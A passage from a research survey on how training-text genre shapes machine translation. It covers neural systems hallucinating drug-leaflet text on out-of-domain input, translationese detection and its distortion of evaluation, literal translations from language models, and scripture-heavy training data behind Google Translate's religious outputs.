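The only annotator was the paper's main author, who knew what the study expected to find. The systems' names were hidden, but leftover German words could still identify the statistical system. The definition is also broad, since it counts a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning whether or not its content resembles a drug leaflet. Still, later studies with other annotators found similar rates. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) used two native German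 speakers and reported rates of 33% and 35% for two versions of a medical system. *Progressive Translation* (Wang, Liu and Lam, 2023) also used two annotators and reported 39%. Agreement within each pair was only moderate, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of about a third.

Unknown words explain only some of the failures. The training text lacked 2.4% of the words in the medical test set, 9.4% in law, and 18–20% in the other three. Software text had the most unknown words, but the neural system scored higher on it (17.1 BLEU) than on subtitles (3.4) or the Koran (1.1).

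Müller and colleagues also trained a system on all five kinds of text to check whether the other test sets were inherently harder than the medical one. It scored 61.4 on medical text, 62.3 on law, 44.7 on software, 18.5 on subtitles and 15.9 on the Koran. They conclude that the out-of-domain sets are not inherently harder, which holds for law but not for subtitles or the Koran, where scores stayed more than 40 points below medical text even with relevant training data. Translators of films and scripture may word their translations more freely, which BLEU penalises. For subtitles, the rise from 3.4 to 18.5 is a better estimate of how much the lack of suitable training text had lowered the score than the whole gap between the medical and subtitle scores.

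### How a neural system loses the source

A statistical system has to account for every source word, if only by copying it. A neural system chooses each word from the source and the English already written:

p(translation | source) = p(word 1 | source) × p(word 2 | source, word 1) × p(word 3 | source, words 1–2) × …

The formula doesn't require the English translation to cover the whole source text. Koehn and Knowles estimated that even on news, where their neural and statistical systems had equal BLEU scores, the neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words and the statistical system dropped 2,274.

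During training, the network predicts each word from the German source and the preceding words of the human translation. In formulaic text, the preceding words are often enough. In a drug leaflet, for example, "machines" is a safe prediction after "Do not drive or use" regardless of the German, so training does little to teach the network to use the German at that point.

Wang and Sennrich give an example of what can follow. A verse of the Koran, *So höre nicht auf die Ableugner*, tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. Their medical system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." The probable sequence is easy to reconstruct:

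1. The German is a negative command, so "Do not" is a reasonable beginning.
2. *Ableugner* ("deniers") is not a word one expects in medical text, so the source gives the network little help in choosing what comes next.
3. The words "Do not" give it more help, because drug leaflets often continue them with "drive".
4. With "Do not drive" in place, the rest of the warning is by far the likeliest continuation, and each new word makes the leaflet more certain.

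Sometimes a translation stops following the source partway through a sentence. Müller and colleagues' medical system translated a German legal sentence comparing Turkish production with Chinese production, and ended it with "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Drug manufacturers grow proteins in these cells. The translation followed the German as far as "Chinese", then continued with a familiar phrase from the medical training text.

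Wang and Sennrich measured this loss of influence. They paired the correct translation of each out-of-domain sentence with a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They then computed the probability that the network gave to each word of both, given the German source. The correct translation had a clear advantage only in the first few words. Once a few words were in place, the network gave the rest of the unrelated medical sentence about the same average probability as the rest of the correct translation. With medical input, the correct translation's early advantage was much larger, which makes a hallucination less likely to start.

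This also explains why hallucinations rose from 27–28% of outputs to 37–39% when Wang and Sennrich raised the number of partial translations kept during the search from 1 to 50. The more thorough search kept medical sentences with improbable openings long enough for them to score higher than the correct translation.

The mixture formula from the first section accounts for only part of this. A system trained entirely on medical text gives every other genre a weight of zero, so it should write like a leaflet, but a good predictor could still convey the content of the verse in that style. The content is lost as well only when the network gets too little usable information from its source. This can happen when the source text is unfamiliar, when it is nonsense (which some systems have translated as religious prose), or when the system had too little training data. When Koehn and Knowles trained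 an English–Spanish system on only 0.4 million words, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as *Un órgano de coordinación para el anuncio de libre determinación* ("A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination"), which reads like a diplomatic document.

### Exposure bias and other explanations

In training, the network continues a human translator's words, but in use it continues its own, including its mistakes. Wang and Sennrich suspected that this mismatch, called exposure bias, teaches the network to rely too much on the preceding words. To test this, they trained their medical systems further with Minimum Risk Training. The network generates several translations of each training sentence, and the method makes those closest to the human version more probable.

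Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% of out-of-domain sentences in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in the other. Both reductions were statistically significant, with 500 sentences judged per system. The BLEU score on medical text hardly changed, so a developer who tested only on medical text would have missed the improvement.

Exposure bias therefore plausibly contributes to hallucinations, but about four-fifths of them remained after the extra training. That training also rewarded whole sentences for resembling the human translation, which might help for reasons unrelated to exposure bias. Müller and colleagues had achieved a similar gain with a method called reconstruction. They trained the network so that the German could be recovered from its English output, which should make it less likely to leave content out. This reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29% but made the translations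 somewhat less fluent. With 100 sentences per domain, the six-point drop could partly be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute the over-reliance on preceding words only partly to exposure bias. They trained a network to write a crude word-for-word version of the source before the final translation, so that it had to deal with each source word. The simplest form of this method reduced hallucinations from 39% to 28% in systems trained on medical text. Two earlier methods that altered the training data in other ways did about as well (28% and 30%), so the result does not identify the cause.

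In their other comparison, a system trained on TED talks hallucinated in only 11% of out-of-domain translations, although it had 180,000 training pairs and the medical system had 600,000. Talks cover many subjects in varied sentences, while leaflets are repetitive, and a network may learn to rely more on preceding words when its training text is more predictable. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the TED system was not tested on subtitles or the Koran, where the medical systems did worst.

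*Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (Yan, Meng and Zhou, 2022) presents evidence that hallucinations begin on the source side of the network, before it produces any translation. Yan and colleagues trained an English–German system on standard news-translation data, used it on TED talks, and tested how well they could predict the correct German words from its internal representations. From the initial representations of the English words, they predicted 39.0% correctly over the whole test set but only 28.6% for sentences with hallucinated translations.

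Yan and colleagues also disabled parts of the network that writes the translation. When they removed one layer's access to the preceding German words, the gap between hallucinated and other sentences stayed at about 11 points. When they removed that layer's access to the English source, the gap fell to 1.8 points. This suggests that the failure is in the link to the source, but removing that link also cut accuracy on the full test set from 59.0% to 23.3%, leaving less room for a gap. They also identified hallucinations automatically, as outputs that shared almost no words with the reference, so some may have been legitimate paraphrases.

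The two accounts are compatible, since a poorly represented source can make a translation start badly and reliance on the preceding words can make it continue badly.

### Training on every kind of text

Training on the missing genres as well largely removes the collapse. Koehn and Knowles's neural system trained on all five corpora translated *Schaue um dich herum* correctly. It scored 30.5 on law, close to the 31.1 of the system trained only on law, and beat the specialised neural systems on medical text, the Koran and subtitles. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, training on all five kinds of text raised the average score on the four non-medical sets from 11.7 to 35.4, while the score on medical text stayed about the same.

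Software text was the exception, with the specialised neural system scoring 42.1 and the combined one 35.3. Software supplied only about 2% of the words in the combined corpus, which may explain the lower score, but the statistical system's score on software rose from 39.8 to 44.7 with the same mixture. Müller and colleagues cut their subtitles from about 23 million sentence pairs to one million to keep them from dominating the other sources.

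Combining corpora also adds data, which helps a neural system regardless of genre, and neither experiment separated the benefit of variety from the benefit of size. Neither experiment tested the combined system on a sixth kind of text, so the results show that a system can translate genres it was trained on, but not whether it can translate unfamiliar ones.

### Language models on the same problem

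General language models are pretrained on text from many genres, so even those given narrow further training have learned from more than one. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) repeated the five-domain test with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, training each copy further on translations from one domain. These models did better than conventional neural systems both in and out of domain, but they still lost quality when the training and test domains differed. The loss reached 40 BLEU points when the model trained on the Koran translated legal text.

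The example errors that Pang and colleagues printed are milder than those from 2017. In one subtitle, a speaker tells the listener that the only way to help a woman is to examine the crime scene. The medical model produced "the scene of the accident", and the Koran model produced "If you do not, you will not be able to help her." The first has one wrong word, and the second omits the crime scene. Pang and colleagues did not report how often such errors occurred, so their rate cannot be compared with the 35%.

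They also trained models on all five domains together. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 1.7 points below the specialised model on the Koran. The version with 13 billion scored only 0.3 points below it there and beat the specialised models on the other four domains. Larger models can apparently learn several genres together with less loss of quality in any one of them.

More recent studies mostly test general models without training them on a single domain. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores for a range of open models of 39.5 BLEU on law, 26.7 on medical text and 12.4 on literature. These averages mix the effects of genre and language, since the literary tests included English into Kazakh, where scores were close to zero, while the medical tests included English into French.

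*HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by using only Chinese and English. It tested 22 systems on 10,000 difficult passages from 12 domains, translated in both directions. A language model scored each translation out of 100, and a separate measure counted how many specialist terms exactly matched the expected translation.

| Domain | Average quality score | Specialist terms matched |
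|---|---|---|
| Law | 91.9 | 58.6% |
| Healthcare | 90.6 | 61.4% |
| Education | 90.3 | 49.5% |
| Science and technology | 87.7 | 66.1% |
| Audiovisual media | 82.8 | 54.6% |
| History | 75.7 | 44.8% |

The law and healthcare scores show no drop comparable to the collapse of 2017. Stronger models also lose less on difficult specialist text. Translating from Chinese, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.9 on a general benchmark and 91.4 on this one, while a small version of Google's Gemma 4 fell from 88.9 to 78.4. The term counts are lower limits, because a valid synonym counts as a miss. Even so, the education figures suggest that a translation can read well and still lack the terms a specialist would expect.

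History's low score is not good evidence of a default carried over from other genres. The model that selected the passages also rated history the hardest domain to translate, and Li and colleagues point to its personal names, classical official titles and old documentary language. Similarly, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a paper on the Greek physician Galen, found that the rarity of terms in existing corpora helps to flag passages likely to contain critical errors. A shortage of relevant text fits both findings better than a surplus of some other kind.

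*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading systems struggle to translate. In one English sentence, two new nurses share the men's world record for 100 metres. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine Czech word for "nurses", although the men's record implies that the nurses are men. The outputs kept the rest of the content, unlike those from 2017. Because contributors searched for failures, the collection cannot show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use.

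## Translated text as a register of its own

A system that learns German from Europarl learns mostly from translations. Translated text differs slightly but measurably from text originally written in the same language, and these differences are usually called translationese. *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese* (Rabinovich and Wintner, 2016) traces the term to Martin Gellerstam, who in 1986 described a statistical influence of the source language rather than poor translation.

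Translators tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more conventional phrasing than other writers. They also spell out connections with words like "therefore" and "moreover" and carry over traces of the source language. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mild example, in which a language model translated a German sentence as "However, at high temperatures this hardness did diminish somewhat." This keeps the German order, with "at high temperatures" near the front. A revised version reads "However, this hardness did diminish somewhat at high temperatures." Both are correct, and a reader might not notice anything odd about the first until a whole page was written that way.

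Translationese fits the definition of a register fairly well, because a translator works in a particular situation, restating someone else's finished text for new readers. It also occurs within other registers, since people translate debates, novels and news.

### Detecting a translation

Most detectors are simple classifiers. Researchers collect passages whose origin they know and turn each one into a list of frequencies, such as how often it contains "the" or "therefore". A learning program gives each frequency a weight, positive if it is typical of translations and negative if it is typical of originals. The detector then calls a new passage a translation if this score is above zero:

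score = constant + w₁ × (frequency of feature 1) + w₂ × (frequency of feature 2) + …

Hansard is convenient for studying translated text because it records which language each member spoke. Kurokawa, Goutte and Isabelle (2009), in *Automatic Detection of Translated Text and its Impact on Machine Translation*, used about 4.5 million sentence pairs from 1996 to 2007. They divided the text into blocks, which are runs of sentences with the same original language, and tested the classifier only on blocks it had not been trained on. The classifier labelled about 90% of blocks correctly using pairs of adjacent English words, and about 85% when they replaced every word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. It labelled 77% of single sentences correctly using word pairs.

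Some of the strongest clues were linguistic. "A couple of" pointed to an English original, probably because French has no direct equivalent, and frequent use of "the" and of prepositions pointed to a French one. Others were the names of political parties. Members of the Bloc Québécois usually speak French, so the label "BQ" beside a speaker's name predicts the original language for reasons unrelated to translation. Block length may also have helped, since blocks from French averaged about 320 English words and blocks from English about 1,520, and length affects how many different words a block contains. This concern applies less to the result for single sentences.

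Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, excluded party names by counting only 300 function words, such as "the", "of" and "me", which carry grammar but little subject matter. They took English passages of about 2,000 words from Europarl, half originals and half translations from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish. Their classifier distinguished translations from originals with 96.7% accuracy. "Therefore" was nearly twice as common in the translations as in the originals, "moreover" was more than four times as common, and "he" was less than half as common. "Indeed" and "actually" were rarer in translations, so translators don't add connecting words of every kind.

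A second classifier identified which of the five languages a translation came from in 92.7% of cases, so each source language leaves its own traces. These traces can mislead a detector trained on translations from a different language. Koppel and Ordan trained classifiers on translations from one language and tested them on translations from another. Among French, Italian and Spanish, accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 91.5%. When one of the two languages was Finnish, it was mostly around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The word "me" made up 0.15% of the original English, 0.03% of translations from Finnish and 0.20% of translations from German. A detector that has learned from Finnish translations to treat "me" as a sign of original English will therefore misclassify translations from German.

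### When the detector has learned the corpus

Koppel and Ordan also used English newspaper articles published with the *International Herald Tribune*, some of them translated from Greek, Hebrew or Korean. A classifier trained and tested on these articles reached 86.3% accuracy. One trained on Europarl and tested on the articles reached 64.8%, and one trained on the articles and tested on Europarl reached 58.8%.

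| Word | Europarl, original | Europarl, translated | Newspapers, original | Newspapers, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| therefore | 0.153% | 0.287% | 0.011% | 0.031% |
| however | 0.216% | 0.241% | 0.078% | 0.129% |
| also | 0.460% | 0.657% | 0.305% | 0.453% |

In both corpora, translators used all three words more than original writers did. But politicians use them so much more than journalists do that even the translated articles contain fewer of them than the original speeches. A detector that learned its threshold from the parliamentary speeches would therefore classify the translated articles as originals.

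The source languages changed along with the genre in that test, so either could have caused the drop. Rabinovich and Wintner kept the source language constant by using English originals and translations from French in Europarl, Hansard and a collection of literary classics. They again counted function words. Accuracy was 94.7% to 98.1% when the classifier was trained and tested on the same corpus, but 56.2% to 64.3% when it was tested on a different one. It was only about 60% between Europarl and Hansard, although both are parliamentary records. Training on two of the corpora and testing on the third gave 64.1% at best.

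They then removed the labels, mixed Europarl and Hansard passages in equal numbers, and had a clustering program sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the two parliaments with 93.7% accuracy but matched original versus translated text with only 50.3%, about what chance would give. But when the program first separated the parliaments and then split each group in two, it distinguished originals from translations with 91.3% accuracy. With literature added as a third source, accuracy fell to 67.5%.

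Topic can also mislead a detector. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, studied German paragraphs from Europarl, half of them original and half translated from Spanish. Earlier work had found that a neural classifier relied partly on place names, since speakers from Spain mention Barcelona more than German speakers do. To estimate how far topic alone could go, Borah and colleagues had a program group the paragraphs by topic without knowing their origin. They then labelled each group by whichever kind of paragraph was more common in it:

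topic floor = Σ over topics of max(originals in topic, translations in topic) ÷ total paragraphs

The result was 0.62, so they recommend a baseline of 62% for this corpus instead of 50%. The neural classifier scored 92%, and 89% after they masked the names of people, places and organisations. Given only parts of speech, it scored 78%. Most of its success therefore doesn't depend on names, though the masking was incomplete. In a test on similar text, the name-detection program had found only 42% of the names.

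High accuracy on held-back passages from the same corpus shows that the two sets differ, but the difference may come from translation, the speakers, their subjects or the way clerks edited the record. The case for translationese is stronger when accuracy stays high on a different corpus, or when researchers have hidden the other clues.

### The direction of translation

The sentence pairs used to train translation systems don't indicate which side is the original. Kurokawa and colleagues tested whether the original language affects translation by training statistical systems on Hansard pairs originally written in French, on pairs originally written in English, and on all of them.

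| Training pairs | Number of pairs | French originals into English, BLEU | English originals into French, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally French | 0.9 million | 36.2 | 30.1 |
| Originally English | 3.6 million | 33.7 | 38.0 |
| All | 4.5 million | 36.1 | 36.9 |

For French originals, training only on pairs translated from French worked as well as training on the whole corpus, which is five times larger. For English originals, leaving out the pairs translated from French raised the score by 1.1 points. When the researchers' sentence classifier chose between the two specialised systems, the score was about 0.6 points higher than with the system trained on everything. Choosing by the true labels gave about the same gain.

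They considered Hansard uniform enough to attribute the difference to translation direction alone. Their own list of clues makes this less certain, because the original language is also correlated with party, and parties have favourite topics. But Rabinovich and Wintner report that later studies found the same advantage for more language pairs. Those studies also found that a statistical system works better when its model of the target language is built from translated text rather than originals.

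The scoring may partly explain that last result, which looks odd because original text should be the better guide to natural language. The BLEU reference is usually a translation itself, so a system that writes translationese can match it more closely. Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, demonstrated this with an English–French neural system. They used a classifier to guess which French sentences in the training data were originals and tagged those pairs, so they could later ask the system for French in the style of either originals or translations.

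| Output | BLEU | Adequacy on a six-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 43.9 | 4.51 |
| Tagged system, in the style of translations | 44.6 | 4.67 |
| Tagged system, in the style of originals | 41.5 | 4.72 |

The output in the style of originals had the lowest BLEU score, so a researcher who looked only at BLEU would have rejected it. But French-speaking raters slightly preferred it, finding it more fluent than the ordinary system's output in 31.9% of comparisons and less fluent in 26.6%; the rest were ties. The ordinary system translated "tax free" literally as *libre d'impôt*, while the tagged one used *pas imposable* ("not taxable"), the phrase found in French documents. The raters often disagreed with each other, and the small difference in adequacy between the two tagged outputs was not significant.

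### Translated test sets

Translationese can also distort a test when it appears in the source text. WMT, an annual translation competition, used to save money by using the same test sentences in both directions, so about half of the Chinese sentences in a Chinese–English test had been translated from English. These sentences should be easier to translate back into English because they are simplified, explicit and already follow English patterns.

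*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) compared the two halves of these tests for systems entered in 2017 and 2018. Human judges gave nearly every system higher scores when the source was a translation. The average difference on a 100-point scale ranged from 1.65 points (Russian into English) to 18.04 points (English into Latvian).

The two halves contained different news articles, but easier articles can't readily explain the pattern. Articles first written in English scored 7.7 points higher when systems translated from German into English, and articles first written in German scored 6.5 points higher when systems translated from English into German. If one set of articles were easier, it would score higher in both directions. BLEU scores, by contrast, were higher for articles first written in English in both directions, by 10.0 and 6.3 points,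 so for this language pair BLEU seems to reflect the articles more than the direction.

*The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) also found that translationese in test sets inflated human evaluation scores across 17 translation directions. The effect was smaller in directions where the best systems already translated well.

Score inflation matters less if it affects all systems equally, and rankings by human judges mostly stayed similar. It matters more when a system is compared with human translators. *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2020) re-examined a 2018 claim that a Chinese–English system had matched human translators. On sentences originally written in Chinese, human translations averaged 67.1 and the best system 64.8, which was not a statistically significant difference. On sentences translated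 into Chinese from English, the best system scored significantly higher than the human translations, 73.8 to 70.0. The judges had seen only 92 different sentences originally written in Chinese and 89 translated from English, too few to settle the matter. WMT stopped using translated source sentences in 2019.

### Literal translations from language models

Language models might avoid translationese because they learn from far more original text than any earlier translation system. Li and colleagues tested this by having five models, including GPT-4 and ALMA, a family of open models specialised for translation, translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. Three professional translators marked every stretch that was unnatural or too literal, and a document counted as translationese if these stretches made up more than a fifth of it.

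On average, 45.0% of the Chinese translations and 51.1% of the English ones met that definition. The Chinese figures ranged from 36.0% for the larger ALMA model to 76.0% for Mistral-7B, a small general model. Asking for natural language in the prompt did not reliably help, and in one comparison GPT-4's share rose from 50% to 53%. But when GPT-4 translated and then polished its own translation, its share fell from 43% to 25%, so it could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked only to translate. In terms of the mixture formula, the word "translate" may itself be evidence for the translated register.

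Li and colleagues attribute the problem to supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example requests paired with good answers. They measured each translation's perplexity, which is how improbable the text was according to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Translations that the professionals had marked more heavily tended to have higher perplexity, especially in Chinese, so the model had apparently learned which wording was natural from its general training. The professionals then examined 500 examples from ALMA's fine-tuning data for each language pair. More than a fifth of the text was translationese in 40.4% of the Chinese examples and 34.2% of the English ones. These examples were single sentences, in which one awkward phrase can easily make up more than a fifth of the text, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for whole documents.

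The best evidence comes from changing the training examples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same source sentences. They trained one on the existing reference translations, one on references polished by GPT-4, and one on new translations by GPT-4. The third copy tested whether any benefit came merely from imitating a stronger model.

| Fine-tuning examples | Perplexity, English–Chinese | Perplexity, German–English | Average human rank, English–Chinese | Average human rank, German–English |
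|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing references | 103.3 | 84.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New GPT-4 translations | 104.9 | 88.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Polished references | 90.0 | 72.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

(Lower is better in every column. Perplexity is for single sentences.)

The professionals ranked the output of the model trained on polished references as the most natural in both directions. An automatic estimate of translation quality also rose slightly, so the more natural wording doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. Discarding the examples with the highest perplexity required fewer resources. Removing the top 20% improved both naturalness and estimated quality, but removing too many made both worse. The evidence for filtering is weaker because Li and colleagues used perplexity both to choose the examples and to judge the result.

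The experiment shows that literal examples in fine-tuning make a model's translations more literal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining and later stages of training might also contribute.

### English patterns where nobody asked for a translation

A model might also write translationese when it answers directly in another language. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 the opening sentence of a European Parliament speech and asked for a continuation in German, Spanish or Greek. For Pashto, they asked for the beginning of a Wikipedia article. They then ran the outputs through classifiers trained only on human originals and human translations.

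The German classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. The Spanish figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The classifiers may have learned features of their corpus rather than of translation, so the researchers added two checks. They had the models write in English, where translation from English can't be the explanation, and they repeated the work on a version of Europarl restricted to confirmed native speakers. With the restricted data, the English texts showed little or no translationese, and the share of German texts labelled as translated was still 18 to 26 percentage points higher than the English share. Accuracy on human text fell, from 99.8% to 88.5% for Spanish, so the original classifiers had probably relied partly on features of the corpus.

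The percentages don't measure how unnatural the texts sound, because the classifier has to put every text into one of two categories, and a machine-written speech may belong in neither. A native German speaker who read a small sample of single sentences judged none of Gemini's and 37.5% of Llama's to be translated. The word counts help to explain why the reader's judgments differed from the classifier's, since readers notice an odd word more easily than a slight shortage of a common one. The models largely avoided *äußerst* ("extremely"), which is a sign of translation in human text, but they used *auch* ("also"), a sign of original German, at a rate closer to that of translations.

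Valentini and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may impose English patterns on their output because, as other research suggests, they process text partly through internal representations closest to English. Or they may imitate translated text in their training data. Greek and Pashto texts showed less translationese than German and Spanish ones, which would fit the second explanation if the models had seen fewer translations into Greek and Pashto. But both languages also have flexible word order, and some of the Pashto Wikipedia articles used as originals may themselves be translations.

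The experiment can't separate these causes because neither model's pretraining text is documented well enough. Work on fine-tuning gives the training-data explanation some support. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) cites two studies in which models that learned to follow instructions from translated examples came to favour natural, idiomatic language less.

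## Translation systems trained on scripture

Translations are a small part of the text available in German or French, but in many smaller languages they make up nearly everything a translation system can learn from, and most of them are religious.

### Bibles and Jehovah's Witnesses magazines

Churches and missionaries translate scripture to teach believers and win converts, so they have a reason to work in languages that publishers and governments neglect. Over 2,000 languages have a Bible translation, often several, according to *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024). Translators take great care over these versions, and many are free to use in electronic form. Researchers have gathered them into large collections. The Johns Hopkins University Bible Corpus covers more than 1,600 languages, according to *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022), and *The eBible Corpus*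 (2023) contains 1,009 translations.

Scripture collections cover many languages but hold little text in each. A full Bible has about 30,000 verses and under a million words, far less than Europarl has in each of its languages. Many languages have only a New Testament. *First Attempt at Building Parallel Corpora for Machine Translation* (2023) describes a search for text in 13 languages of Northeast India. A Bible website supplied 30,017 sentence pairs for Angami, which has about 150,000 speakers, but only 7,185 for Karbi, which has about 2.5 million. The researchers found no other public text in any of the 13 languages.

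The other large source is the Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination that publishes its magazines in hundreds of languages. For *JW300*, Agić and Vulić (2019) collected text from the denomination's website, mainly articles from *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, and matched the language versions sentence by sentence. The corpus has about 109 million sentences in over 300 languages and averages 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair. *The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021) counts 101 African languages in the corpus.

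JW300 was most useful for language pairs that nobody else had covered. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021) compares it with OPUS, a large public collection of parallel text. For English and German, OPUS had over 100 million sentence pairs and JW300 had 2.1 million. For Afrikaans and Croatian, OPUS had 300,000 and JW300 had 990,000. The magazines in JW300 also cover more topics than scripture does, with articles on money, transport and family life.

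Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for African languages, used JW300 to train many of its early translation systems. The case study *Masakhane* reports that a 2023 legal audit by a research centre in Nairobi found that the Jehovah's Witnesses' website prohibits text and data mining. Masakhane asked for permission, the Jehovah's Witnesses refused, and the network stopped using the corpus. It could no longer share models trained on JW300 and turned to text that African communities collect themselves. Research exceptions in European or American copyright law might have allowed the same work there, but most African countries have no clear equivalent.

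### The religious share of web text

Web crawls for small languages often collect the same religious texts. MADLAD-400 is a web dataset covering 419 languages. Hutchinson reports that its creators checked a preliminary version with 498 languages and found "significant amounts" of Bible text in 141 of them and of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37. Glot500, which presents a language model for about 500 languages, likewise notes a higher proportion of religious text than in earlier comparable work. Neither description gives a percentage.

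In *FineWeb2* (2025), a web corpus for training language models, Bible and Wikipedia websites supply over half the documents for 1,320 of 1,868 combinations of language and script, and most of those documents come from Bible websites. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes another web corpus, in which religious sites often supply over three quarters of the text in African languages.

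The tools that sort web pages by language may increase the share of scripture in training text. *ConLID* (2025) lists a corpus for training such tools that contains only Bible text for 1,254 languages. A tool trained on scripture in a language may recognise scripture more reliably than chat messages, and so let more of it into the next corpus.

A genre's share of the whole corpus therefore says little about a model's default in a small language. The mixture formula from the first section needs a separate set of weights for each language:

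p(text | language) = Σ over genres g of w(g | language) × p(text | g, language)

Suppose scripture makes up 0.1% of a corpus but 90% of its text in one language. When the model writes in that language, the relevant weight is 90%. A model trained on many languages may also apply what it has learned from news or conversation in one language to another, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Prophecies from Google Translate

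In July 2018, Motherboard reported that Google Translate was turning nonsense into religious prophecy. Typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a message that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and later mentioned the end times and the return of Jesus. Strings of "ag", entered as Somali, produced phrases about the "sons of Gershon" and measurements in cubits.

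Some users blamed demons, and others suspected that Google had trained the system on private messages. Justin Burr, a Google spokesperson, denied that Google had used private messages. He said the system learned from translations on the web and that nonsense input produced nonsense output. He declined to say whether the training text included religious works. After Motherboard sent Google one of the examples, that translation disappeared from the service.

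Researchers outside Google could only guess the cause. Alexander Rush of Harvard suspected Google's recent switch to neural translation, since neural systems can hallucinate when the input is unfamiliar. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies noted that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which gave the strangest results, had relatively little translated text. He suggested that Google might have trained on the Bible for these languages, and Rush agreed that this could explain some of the outputs.

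Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, discussed the religious output in a January 2019 interview with James Vincent of The Verge, *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language*. He said the usual cause was a large amount of religious text in the training data. When the input is gibberish, the system picks something common in the target-language side of that data, and for some languages the first translations Google had found were Bibles. If Google had trained the system on legal documents, it would have produced legal language instead.

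The English output in the "dog" example depended on the English text that Google had paired with Maori, which may have been largely religious even though English has plenty of secular text. Hughes's explanation agrees with the mixture formula, because gibberish gives no evidence of genre and leaves only the prior for that language pair. But he was speaking generally and did not say what the Maori data contained. The Bible alone can't account for the output, since the Doomsday Clock dates from 1947. Modern religious writing is a more likely source.

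Meaningful input can also produce similar output. In the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*, Google Translate turned an English sentence into Marathi, and an open neural system translated it back. The original sentence, about the UN Human Rights Office in Colombia and a group of strikers, became one about children in the United States who "are now serving at the United States branch office of Jehovah's Witnesses". A web search for the new sentence found no match, so the system had probably composed it rather than copied it. Marathi has over 80 million speakers, so even a widely spoken language can have little varied parallel text. This is only one example, and the Marathi input was itself a machine translation that may have contained errors.

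### Experiments with Bible-trained systems

In *Measuring Semantic Abstraction of Multilingual NMT with Paraphrase Recognition and Generation Tasks*, Tiedemann and Scherrer (2018) trained neural translation systems entirely on Bible translations. The basic system translated between English and French, and others added some or all of 16 further languages. They then had the systems translate English into English, which the systems had not been trained to do, to produce paraphrases. The test included everyday sentences from Tatoeba, a website where volunteers contribute sentences and translations.

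| Everyday sentence | Output of a Bible-trained system |
|---|---|
| Have you never eaten a kiwi? | Have you not eaten sour grapes? |
| Do you have a cellphone? | Do you have a scorpion? |
| Could I park my car here? | Do I get up here with my cavalry? |
| She has no brothers. | For she has no brothers. |
| He slept soundly. | And, behold, he rose up quickly. |

The Bible doesn't mention kiwis, mobile phones or cars, so the first three errors are due to topic. The systems replaced each unknown thing with something from the ancient world, which for the kiwi was another fruit. All the words in "She has no brothers" do appear in scripture. The output keeps the meaning but adds "For", a common opening in biblical prose, so this is a fairly clear effect of genre. In the last example, the output has a biblical opening and the meaning also changes.

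Tiedemann and Scherrer chose these examples from several systems and did not count how often such errors occurred. The "behold" sentence came from one of the weakest systems, whose extra language was Breton, with only 1,781 verses.

In *From Priest to Doctor*, Marashian, Rice and colleagues (2024) measured how well a system trained on the New Testament in one language could translate government and medical documents from English into that language. They used mBART, a neural network pretrained on 25 languages, and trained it further on 7,000 to 8,000 verses in a new language. They used Croatian, Icelandic, Maltese, Polish and Ukrainian, none of which were in mBART's pretraining data, as stand-ins for small languages, because few small languages have suitable test documents.

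They compared this baseline with four ways of adapting it, using a bilingual dictionary and, in most cases, English documents from the new domain:

- DALI replaces each English word in the documents with its dictionary translation. The system then trains on these crude translations together with the Bible verses.
- LeCA adds dictionary translations to the input sentence and lets the system copy them into its output.
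- CPT continues mBART's pretraining on documents in which dictionary translations have replaced some of the English words. The system then trains on the Bible verses.
- The combined method uses all three.

The table gives average scores. ChrF resembles BLEU but compares sequences of characters, so a correct word with the wrong ending gets partial credit.

| Method | Government, BLEU | Medical, BLEU | Government, ChrF | Medical, ChrF |
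|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible verses only | 0.85 | 1.29 | 18.97 | 18.28 |
| DALI | 5.76 | 13.47 | 39.66 | 42.47 |
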